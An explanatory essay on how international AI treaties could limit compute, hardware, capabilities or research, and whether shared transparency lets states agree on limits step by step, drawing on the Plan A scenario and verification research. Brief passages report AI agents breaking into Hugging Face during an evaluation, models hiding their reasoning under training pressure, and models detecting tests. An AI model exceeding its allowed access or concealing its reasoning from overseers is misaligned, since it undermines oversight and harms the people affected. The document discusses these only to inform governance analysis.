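# Adjustable international agreements on AI: can transparency make step-by-step treaty-making work?

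## What an AI agreement would limit, and why fixed limits go out of date

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence, states make commitments about how they, and the companies under their laws, build or use AI systems. As of December 2026, no treaty limits the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time. Under most proposals for such a treaty, the parties would write down a limit and then check that everyone keeps to it, as in arms control. Speed is a problem because treaties often take years to negotiate, while AI models change a great deal in a few months.

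One response is an adjustable agreement, whose parties expect to change the limits after signing and decide in advance how to do so. Some researchers go further and argue that if each state could see what the others were building, states could agree on limits one at a time, as needed, without a comprehensive treaty.

### Four things to limit

An agreement could limit the hardware, the training runs developers carry out on it, what the finished models can do, or the research behind them.

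In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a detailed treaty, led by the United States and China, that would limit AI hardware. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to delay superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every cognitive task) until someone can build it safely. Their draft forbids anyone to gather more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would also cover computing clusters much smaller than the big data centers.

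The same draft limits training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, often measured in FLOP. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would have prohibited its training.

A limit on measured capabilities applies to the model itself rather than to the inputs used to build it. The current example comes from companies, though states could adopt it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. Each lab would promise not to cross the next limit until its ability to understand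 and monitor AI behavior had reached some milestone.

Finally, an agreement could limit research practices. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to cap the share of their computing power that goes into making models more capable. In their illustration, that share drops from 64% to 19%, and most of the freed chips go to serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year.

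A cap on the size of training runs is the best running example, because it is a single number and lawmakers already use a similar one. California's SB 53 requires AI developers to make disclosures once training passes a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a treaty signed today instead banned training any model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

### How fast the models move

The best-known measure of the pace of change is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), from the independent evaluator METR, reports that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

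Doubling every 3.6 months amounts to roughly a tenfold increase each year. If the trend holds and negotiators spend eighteen months drafting a limit based on the models available when they start, the best models will be able to handle tasks 32 times as long by the time they sign.

The trend looks more reliable than the individual measurements. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and carried the uncertainty about human completion times through to the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human timings had a systematic error as large as the spread between people. That hardly affects whether a limit will go out of date, but it matters a lot for a treaty that says "no model above 40 hours". A factor of 2.3 is equivalent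 to more than four months of progress at the current rate, and two governments could argue for all of that time about whether a model exceeded the limit.

This growth need not involve larger training runs. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. The next day, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the count includes the later training stages as well as the first, and called the news bad for proposed agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves open whether Anthropic's strongest models used more, and that the amount of compute that matters is whatever the dangerous capabilities require. Both points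 are fair, but the imaginary treaty would still have let through most of a leading developer's 2026 releases in its first year, without any cheating.

Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion about domestic law. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic had treated 10²⁶ as a starting point when it backed SB 53, and that since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish also said that reliance on the higher number had left the Hugging Face affair outside regulation. (In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.)

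### A 10²⁶ cap, two years on

How quickly does such a cap loosen? Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer a way to put a number on it. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability, then related a model's capability *C* to its training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* · log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the gain in capability from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimates of *k* from families of models that share a training recipe averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell about sixfold each year (*e*^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6).

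Apply that to the treaty. On the day of signature, 10²⁶ operations buy whatever 10²⁶ operations buy. A year later the same run gives a model that would have taken 6 × 10²⁶ operations at signature. After two years the equivalent is 3.6 × 10²⁷, or thirty-six times the cap. The text of the treaty has not changed and every party has obeyed it. To hold the permitted capability where it started, the parties would have had to cut the cap to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. (By the same arithmetic, the tenfold cut that Anthropic recommends makes up for about fifteen months.)

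The sixfold figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mostly because their three model families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, yield different values of *k*. A much smaller experiment suggests a rate near the low end. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with the public recipes and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, and found a 12-fold efficiency gain from better data and 3.7-fold from better models. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. But their runs stopped at 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of the cap, and covered only the first stage of training. Ho and colleagues suspect that efficiency may improve faster at larger scales, but they lacked the data to test this. The labs' secret recipes may also be better than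 the public ones.

| Efficiency gain per year | What a 10²⁶ cap permits after one year, in first-year operations | After two years | Cap that would hold capability steady after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1.9-fold | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 6-fold | 6 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 50-fold | 5 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10²² |

A treaty could schedule automatic cuts to the cap, such as a sixfold drop every January, but the schedule would have to be set before anyone knows how fast the cap should fall. As the last column shows, the right cap after two years could be anywhere from 10²⁶ down to 4 × 10²². If the scheduled cuts are too slow, the cap stops binding, and if they are too fast, it bans models that everyone already uses safely.

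A stale cap is not a useless one. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, and algorithmic progress at constant compute would have supplied about 0.3 of that. So freezing the size of training runs might have slowed the frontier by nearly half. (That assumes the labs would have found the same improvements anyway. A lab that cannot train bigger models might put its spare chips into research on better algorithms, and then the cap would loosen faster.)

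A hardware limit has the same weakness as a compute limit, since better algorithms also get more out of the same 16 chips. A capability limit avoids this problem because it applies however little compute a model needs to reach it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Tenobrus of METR, who for roughly this reason thinks perplexity (pretraining loss in another form) is a better basis for pacing than compute alone. But pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a lab could stay within a loss limit and keep improving its models there. Capability limits based on benchmarks would also go out of date, because most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, after which they can no longer be used to tell a strong model from a stronger one.

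Research limits depend on definitions, and a company under pressure will try to relabel its work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) concede that the boundary of capabilities research is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. That seems sensible for a first draft of a rule, but the rule would need revisiting as soon as people found new ways to make models better.

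### Fixed, adjustable and ad hoc

In a fixed treaty, the 10²⁶ limit is written into the text. To lower it to 10²⁵, the parties must amend the treaty, and each state normally has to ratify the amendment.

An adjustable treaty contains both a limit and a procedure for changing it. The parties can make an adjustment, which is a change to the limit under rules they have already ratified. The draft by Scher and colleagues is one such treaty. Its thresholds can change after it takes effect, and an executive council, at first just the United States and China, governs it. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that fewer parties have to agree to a change. They also admit that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, which is a good reason to expect the first limit to be too high or too low.

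In a series of ad hoc agreements, each deal covers one practice and can lapse without ending the others, and no general code underlies them. For example, two governments alarmed by a training run that a developer is preparing might agree to allow no runs above 10²⁶ operations until the following spring. Some months later, they might make a separate deal about AI agents that run experiments without supervision. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal for a verified US-China deal, makes the fullest case for this approach.

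Under a fixed treaty, the parties must get the limit right at the start. An adjustable treaty lets them change the limit later, but they must first agree on a procedure that they will still trust when it produces a limit they dislike. Ad hoc agreements require neither, but the parties must negotiate each new limit separately, and any of those negotiations can fail.

### Seeing and checking

Whichever form they choose, the parties need information about one another for two purposes. One is verification, which means checking whether a party keeps to an agreed limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this could work for a cap on training runs. Inspectors would first locate the chips. Each data center would then keep a record of what its chips have done, and the inspectors would test that record, for instance by re-running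 a sample of the work in a facility that both sides trust. The data center would pass if the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart think that much of this needs years of development, and that verification will get harder as algorithms improve and it becomes easier to spread one run over many sites.

Shared visibility is broader than verification. It means that each party can observe the others' AI work, including work that no rule yet forbids, well enough and soon enough to act on it. If a Chinese lab used 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that matched the previous year's best American model, verification of the 10²⁶ cap would correctly find no violation. Yet the run would be evidence that the cap had become too loose, and an American government that learned only of the lab's compliance would have no reason to ask for a lower one. Good verification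 can even make this problem worse, because some of the most promising techniques aim to confirm compliance while revealing nothing else about the work.

The plan by Larsen and Dean has a separate part for each job. In the first, companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing between serving customers, safety work and research into new capabilities, and an independent auditor checks the figures. That gives outsiders visibility, and a company could disclose that 64% of its computing goes to capabilities research without breaking any rule. The second part is the cap, and only then is there a limit to verify. (They call the disclosures "verified", meaning that someone has checked that they are true.)

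Companies have begun to publish some of this information, though no limits apply to the figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates its computing power. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators embedded in the company monitor these figures.

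## The argument that visibility makes piecemeal agreement possible

Anthropic decides which of these figures to publish, but under Plan A no frontier lab would have that choice. Each country would let the others see its AI research, and if one of them disliked what another was doing, they would "talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, calls this the central part of the plan because it is how the countries would decide what to regulate.

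The main source is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a year-by-year story by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four co-authors, with a long set of policy supplements. They recommend the deal but don't expect it to happen, though they intend the events that follow from it as predictions. A story like this can show that the steps are consistent with one another, but not whether governments would take them.

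### Plan A's general design

In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, the AI Futures Project has it arriving in 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the text, explains how the deal works in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal has to be worth keeping even for a side that expects the other to cheat.

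The two governments start by taking joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which looks feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them. Next they track down the existing chips. Most are in data centers too big to hide, and they can trace many of the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. They then move the chips into licensed data centers, where each side can use auditors and monitoring devices to follow what the other side's machines are doing. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready.

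The existing companies keep training models in these data centers, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop when the models are roughly as capable as the best human experts. They then use those models, under heavy guard, to work out how to make a superintelligence that does what people want.

The plan also includes total research transparency. Code, algorithms and experiments become public, while the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a finished model) stay secret, since anyone who stole them could run the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the co-authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". As Cotra describes it, anyone outside a lab could also run more or less any experiment that the lab's own researchers could.

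Plan A is only partly piecemeal. The parties settle chips, data centers and access in one very large bargain at the start. The capability ceiling is adjustable, and the parties decide later, case by case, whether to ban particular research practices. A government that likes the piecemeal approach because it avoids a comprehensive treaty would still have to sign a comprehensive deal on access.

### Six premises

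The argument that this can work needs six premises:

1. Good limits cannot be fully specified in advance. Nobody can list today the training methods that will look dangerous in 2031.
2. States can see enough, soon enough. They have to learn of a worrying line of research while stopping it is still cheap.
3. What they see makes restraint safer than racing. A government that watches a rival make a breakthrough must prefer a joint ban to copying the breakthrough.
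4. They can settle disputes over new practices in time, before a practice has spread so far that a ban would mean little.
5. The agreement survives its own revisions. A side that loses one argument has to stay in for the next.
6. States will grant visibility before the limits are settled. They open their labs without knowing what the others will later ask them to give up.

If governments could write good limits at the start, an ordinary treaty would be enough, and nobody would need to give others this much access to their labs. The remaining question is whether agreeing on limits step by step would work instead. Two governments could see everything the other is doing and still fail to agree on a ban, so the race would continue despite the transparency.

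Plan A is also unusual in putting transparency before limits. Arms control tends to start from a promise. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the treaty he and his colleagues drafted, Aaron Scher compares that treaty to the START agreements on nuclear weapons. Under both, a state says it will decommission something, whether certain weapons or a data center, and the others want to check that it has. The limit determines what inspectors look at, whereas under Plan A the parties look at everything and base the limits on what they find.

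### The 2031 case, step by step

The scenario works through one such limit in a passage that *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, quotes at length. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning, meaning AI that keeps learning on the job.

Current models learn mostly during training, and their weights then stay the same however many people use them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why companies want to change this. Much of human workers' value comes from their ability to learn gradually, and a model that could do the same could transform the labor market much faster. Researchers have worked on the problem for decades, but only with small models. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, where a model loses old skills as it learns new ones.

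In the story, the Chinese company thinks that with more investment it could build a model that learns from fairly small amounts of data. Because its research is public, companies and nonprofits around the world notice quickly, and a frantic public argument begins. Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after release, would be worth a lot of money. But developers at this point rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. They build these cases by studying a model before release, so the method fails if the model can acquire new abilities afterwards. The technique would also greatly help any covert project.

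China's regulators think the practice is fine. American regulators and independent risk assessors in the United States find it frightening and want a ban. The regulators can't agree, so the US president calls Xi Jinping. The two leaders bargain, threaten and shout. Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too, and they leave the details to their regulators. Over time, the practices that most countries consider unsafe are banned everywhere, with each country's opinion "weighted by bargaining clout".

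All six premises apply here. Nobody had thought to ban continual learning in 2029. The Americans found out while the results were still preliminary. They asked for a ban, although they could have copied the work. The leaders reached a bargain before anyone had built the system, and China stayed in the deal after conceding. It had also opened its labs years earlier, without knowing that this would lead it to give up a promising technology.

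The case is an easy one in some respects. The company has early results and no customers. Suppose instead that it had been selling a continual learner for six months, that Chinese factories depended on it, and that American companies were using it too. A ban would then take something away from a lot of people, and Xi would have far more reason to refuse. The story also has only one dispute on the leaders' desks. Frontier research might produce a dozen in a year, and presidents can't spend all their time shouting about training methods. (The critique's main complaint is that Plan A has no procedure for such disputes other than bargaining between the powerful.)

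### What the parties would gain

Cotra's enthusiasm for transparency comes from working with limited information at METR, which spent months preparing a public report on the risk that people lose control of AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. METR's staff had to justify every question in advance by showing that it was clearly linked to that risk. They could ask whether a model reasoned in something other than readable text, because they already knew to worry about that, but they could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they liked. For months, only a tiny group inside METR could discuss the material, and when that group was allowed to talk to more people, they raised considerations it had missed. A friend of Cotra's compared the exercise to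 checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner about any doors that might be unlocked.

This is good evidence that narrow questions miss things, and it supports one of the main advantages claimed for Plan A, that it leaves room for unforeseen problems. It is weaker evidence about states, because METR dealt with four American companies that had agreed to help. Two rival governments might read the same training logs and draw opposite conclusions, as the regulators do in the continual-learning case.

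Transparency should also make it less important to define every edge case. Many AI companies say they try not to put too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, since a model penalized for what it writes may learn to hide its thinking. An inspector who can check only what a rule names would need the rule to set a numerical limit on that pressure. With open logs, Cotra argues, researchers at rival companies could point to a training run that broke the spirit of the rule, and would have the expertise and motive to do so. That seems right for companies under one government, but a vague rule between rival governments also has a drawback, because a state that wants to leave the agreement can nearly always find something that violates the rule's spirit.

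Plan A has no global regulator. Each country keeps its own, and because the regulators can see each other's research and rules, they can press one another until the rules match. Officials of a global body working in secret might know things they couldn't tell the governments they were asking to comply, whereas national regulators with open evidence can explain their reasons. But in the scenario's own example, the regulators fail to agree, and two heads of state have to align the rules. The arrangement probably works best for the many small differences that don't need a head of state's attention.

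The advantage that Plan A's authors care about most is wider scrutiny of safety cases. At present, the experts who know most about a frontier model usually work for the company that wants to sell it, so a regulator who needs technical advice has to ask people with a large conflict of interest. If the evidence were public, academics and competitors could look for the mistakes. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project replies to a critic by saying that open research and broad deployment would put the evidence in front of independent researchers and the public, and would leave the most room to learn and experiment. Krier's objections are largely economic, and one concerns the effect on company profits of forcing labs to share their intellectual property. If that effect is large, labs may do less of the research that everyone else is supposed to learn from. (Plan A counts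 some of that as a benefit, since it wants less of a race for better algorithms.)

Cotra doesn't expect to get all this. It would mean forcing some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. Cotra thinks a narrower system built on outside auditors is more likely and could achieve a lot. But it would bring back some of METR's difficulty, because auditors with limited access have to know roughly what they are looking for.

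### Can the limits be written in advance?

The drifting 10²⁶ cap gives some support to the first premise, but in that example the parties know what they want to limit and set the wrong amount. With continual learning, they would not have known what to limit.

Even if the negotiators of 2029 had had the unusual foresight to ban models that go on learning after release, they would have had to decide whether the ban covered products like Macaron-V1, which Mind Lab released in July 2026. According to KrASIA's *Mind Lab puts continual learning to the test with Macaron-V1*, the system switches between small add-on modules, called LoRA adapters, depending on the task. Data from a person's use of the model can go into their own adapter, which keeps updating as they work, and the main model's weights don't need to change. If the ban covered such adapters, it would outlaw a fairly modest kind of personalization.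 If it didn't, a lab could leave its main model alone and put as much learning as it liked into the adapters.

A broad principle might do better than a specific ban. The parties could have agreed in 2029 that nobody may release a system whose abilities can change after testing. That would have covered the Chinese discovery without anyone having to foresee it. In 2031 they would still have had to decide whether an adapter changes what a system can do or only how it responds to a particular customer, and the two sides' regulators might well have disagreed about that too. But the argument would have been narrower, with China asking for an exception to a rule it had already accepted.

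States can't list the dangerous practices ahead of time, but this premise doesn't support everything Plan A's story bases on it. States can still agree at the start on principles that settle some future cases and narrow the disputes over others, and transparency doesn't prevent this.

### The case for a simple halt

The argument so far assumes that the parties want frontier development to continue in some form. If they are willing to stop it, the limits are much easier to write.

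The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted is the clearest example. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, so nobody has to judge whether continual learning is safe in a frontier model, because nobody may train any new frontier model. Inspectors still have the hard task of finding the chips and checking what they are used for, but they don't have to read anyone's algorithms. Plan A concedes this in its comparison of the options, where declarations of computing power and physical inspections are enough for verification, without digital access to the research.

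A halt would also require less technical judgment from officials. Under Plan A, regulators would spend about a decade judging the safety of practices at dozens of companies in many countries, while the models grew more capable and the companies pushed for approval. One bad approval could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Officials enforcing a halt wouldn't need to be good at judging safety cases, because companies wouldn't submit any. For anyone who thinks governments are bad at technical judgment, this is a strong argument for a halt.

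Even a halt would need some revision. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would match what 10²⁶ achieves today after about two and a half years. Progress would probably be slower, since researchers could no longer test their ideas at scale, but the parties would still have to lower the limit or restrict research as well. These revisions would mostly change a couple of numbers, and mostly in one direction. Deciding whether to permit a new way of training models is much more open-ended.

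Plan A responds that a uniform halt wastes the time it gains. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander gives several reasons to think time is limited. The biggest is that deals collapse, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did after barely two years. Another is that inspectors might never find 1.5% of chips, which a cheating state could eventually use to build something dangerous. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, until a dangerous model needs too little hardware for anyone to police. If the parties have a decade or two at most, they should judge each approach by how much safety research it lets them do in that time. Under Plan A, AIs as capable as top human experts would help with the research, and the parties would be studying systems much closer to the ones they fear. Under a halt, they would be studying models from the year they stopped, and what they learned might not apply to later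 models.

This reply is persuasive if the capable models are safe to use and speed up alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some of the halt's supporters doubt both. Plan A also lets the world go on building data centers during the slowdown, which Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares to piling up firewood while holding back a fire. If the deal collapses, the race resumes with far more computing power, and an intelligence explosion could run much faster. A higher chance of collapse therefore makes early research more useful but also makes the added chips more dangerous. Plan A's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side can destroy the other's data centers but would lose its own as a result. A halt that also limited the number of chips would have less need for such a threat.

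The two plans are hard to compare fairly. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) points out that nobody has publicly worked through a rival proposal as a scenario in comparable depth, so the rivals may have difficulties that no one has noticed. However, the halt has a draft treaty of 16 articles, while Plan A leaves the wording of its bans to future regulators. The two plans are also more similar than the argument between them suggests. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) classes both as a global pause and contrasts them with plans for a world in which the race continues.

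A halt has to end unless the parties intend to give up on more advanced AI for good. When it ends, they will have to decide which training runs are safe enough to allow, a judgment they could avoid during the halt. Plan A's scenario begins with a halt of about six months in 2029, before controlled development starts. That may be too short even by the plan's own estimates. If the monitoring equipment takes one or two years to get ready, a ban on large training runs may be the only limit either side can check until then.

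## What states would have to see, and what seeing gives away

Plan A's second premise is that states can see enough of each other's AI development in time to act on it. How much they need to see depends on the limit. To enforce a ban on large training runs, a government has to know where the other side's AI chips are and what they are being used for. To judge whether the ban still makes sense, or whether a new practice needs a limit, it also has to know what the other side's researchers have found.

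### Where the chips are

A government that knows where nearly all of a rival's chips are can put an upper bound on what the rival could be training, but it can't tell whether a particular data center is serving a chatbot or training the next one.

The simplest method is physical inspection, which Scher and Thiergart think could start immediately if governments let inspectors in. Inspectors would visit declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This works well for declared chips, but proving that a state has no others is much harder.

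*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives some idea of how much outsiders can find without a state's help. The research group Epoch AI, looking only for large data centers, used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate those that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Plan A estimates that governments could find 98.5% of chips, assuming they can demand records and enter buildings, which Epoch AI cannot do. No government has yet tried such a search.

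Satellites reliably pick out data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. Whether that is good enough depends on the cap on training compute. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format commonly used for training. If a training run achieves 40% of that, 10,000 H100s need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, so satellites could help enforce a 10²⁶ cap. But if the parties lower the cap to keep pace with algorithms that improve sixfold a year, after two years it would be 2.8 × 10²⁴, which the same 10,000 chips would reach in about eight days. Each time the parties lower the cap, they therefore have to detect smaller sites.

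Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion about falling thresholds in general. They expect the search for undeclared chips to become intractable first. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones should stay feasible for longer, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips and only three companies make the special memory those chips need.

Chips could also help verify their own location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a check in which a trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. The technology exists, but nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. The paper suggests using export controls to test methods that a treaty might need later.

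### What the chips are doing

If a government also knows how the other side uses its chips, it can conclude that no monitored data center has exceeded the cap. The means for this are less mature. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report led from Oxford, rated several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them. For rules about what data centers compute, the answer was "no" today and "yes" after five years of serious effort. (For rules about AI-enabled weapons, it went from "very limited" to "limited".)

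They reached that "yes" on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could spread training over many small data centers, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover. These assumptions make the rating more impressive, but it is still a forecast about equipment that governments have not yet paid for.

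Their preferred scheme works roughly as follows:

1. While a data center runs, trusted equipment produces a cryptographic commitment to the data passing through it. This is a short string that fixes what the data were without revealing them.
2. Later, the inspected state brings the real data to a neutral data center, which both sides have built and both sides guard.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitment. They then run a test that both sides have approved, such as adding up the operations in each training job.
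4. Only the result comes out. The other government learns that no job exceeded 10²⁶ operations, and nothing about how the model works.

Some leading chips already have features that could produce the commitments. Adding new ones would take years, and a chip's maker would struggle to convince a rival that the design contained nothing else. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about separate devices attached to the network, which both sides could inspect, or build together in older factories, perhaps after only several months of focused work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), part of continuing research on this, is about recording everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips when the two sides have no processor they both trust.

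One cruder option, which Scher and Thiergart like, is to wire chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The outside connections could carry the text that a chatbot sends its users, but not the far larger amount of data that chips must exchange during a big training run. Inspectors could check the wiring without reading any code. This would suit a halt better than it would suit Plan A, since it stops large runs altogether.

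The most recent joint work by Chinese and Western scholars, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), is cautious about all this. The paper, which the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, turns the goals of an agreement into concrete claims that someone can check, then discusses three complementary ways of checking them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. These vary in maturity, and the paper calls for more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. It is encouraging that scholars from both countries wrote it together, but sixteen months after the Oxford report, states still can't buy a system for checking each other's training runs.

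### What the research has found

Even if all of that equipment worked perfectly, it would only verify compliance with the cap. It couldn't show that better algorithms had made the cap too loose, because a lab's compliance records could look the same after it became more efficient.

Governments might notice the change by testing finished models, one of the methods suggested in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Such tests could support revising a number in the agreement without anyone reading the lab's code. But they give only a rough signal, because evaluators can't reliably establish the upper limit of what a model can do, and newer models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. The results also arrive only after a lab has built the model.

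When a practice is new, testing the finished product comes too late. In Plan A's continual-learning story, the Americans needed to see the research itself, because they had no finished product to test and could have learned nothing from counting chips or operations.

Some limits need this kind of visibility even for enforcement. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives examples of rules governments might adopt, including one that frontier models must reason in a form people can monitor. The alternative, known as neuralese, is reasoning in strings of numbers that nobody can read. Two models could use the same number of chips for the same number of days, and only one might comply.

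Scher lists 28 ways to check whether anyone is doing forbidden research. Some, such as interviewing researchers and rewarding whistleblowers, would be straightforward to set up. Others need a good deal of development, such as an AI system that reads all the code at a lab and reports only what is relevant to the agreement. Scher is unsure how easily states could verify restrictions on research.

One reason for doubt is that research can leave little physical trace. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of them had needed fewer than 8 H100s or the equivalent. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone own up to 16 H100s or the equivalent outside monitored facilities. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a lab that wants to push the frontier eventually has to test them at a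 scale that others can see. It also helps that fairly few people have the skills, perhaps tens of thousands, though this will help less as AI systems take over more of the research.

All 28 methods also start from a list of forbidden research, and Scher deliberately leaves open what should be on it. To write or extend the list, governments need to know about research that nobody has forbidden. They currently learn about it mostly from what companies choose to publish and from espionage.

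### Coe and Vaynman on why arms control is rare

States could solve much of this by opening every lab to one another, but they have good reasons to refuse. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why countries spend so much on weapons when an agreement to build fewer would leave both sides richer. The usual answer is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can make cheating visible by letting inspectors go wherever they like, but those inspectors would also learn things useful in a war.

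Inspections therefore have to catch cheating often enough to deter the inspected state from trying it, while revealing little enough that the inspecting state would rather keep the deal than break it and exploit what it has learned.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the two can conflict. State A inspects state B. Count an arms race as worth 0 to each, and suppose a deal is worth 40 to each. If B cheats and gets away with it, B receives 100. If A catches B, they go back to racing and B receives 0. Let *p* be the chance that inspections catch cheating. On average, cheating is then worth 100 × (1 − *p*) to B, so B keeps the deal only if

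40 ≥ 100 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* ≥ 0.6.

A faces a temptation too. The more it sees, the more it could gain by tearing up the deal and using the information. Call that gain *s* × *p*, where *s* reflects how many of B's other secrets the inspections expose. A keeps the deal only if

40 ≥ *s* × *p*.

| Exposure (*s*) | Inspections must catch at least | Inspections are safe for B up to | Outcome |
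|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% | A deal is possible |
| 50 | 60% | 80% | A deal is possible between 60% and 80% |
| 100 | 60% | 40% | No deal |

In the last row, both states would be better off with a deal and neither is hiding anything, but no level of inspection satisfies them both. Sharing the gains differently wouldn't help. To keep the deal, B needs at least 100 × (1 − *p*) and A needs at least 100 × *p*. Together they always need at least 100, but the deal produces only 80.

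The first row illustrates Coe and Vaynman's most surprising result. If inspections expose nothing except cheating, the states can always make a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. Suppose successful cheating were worth 1,000 instead of 100. Inspections would then have to catch 96% of it, but B would have no reason to object. (The published model is richer. It runs over many rounds, lets the states bargain over how to share the gains, and lets B shut the inspectors out before starting to build.)

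Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the weapons also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, and the CIA had reportedly used earlier inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspections thorough enough to prove that the weapons were gone would also have shown the United States how to target Saddam. American officials, however, took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

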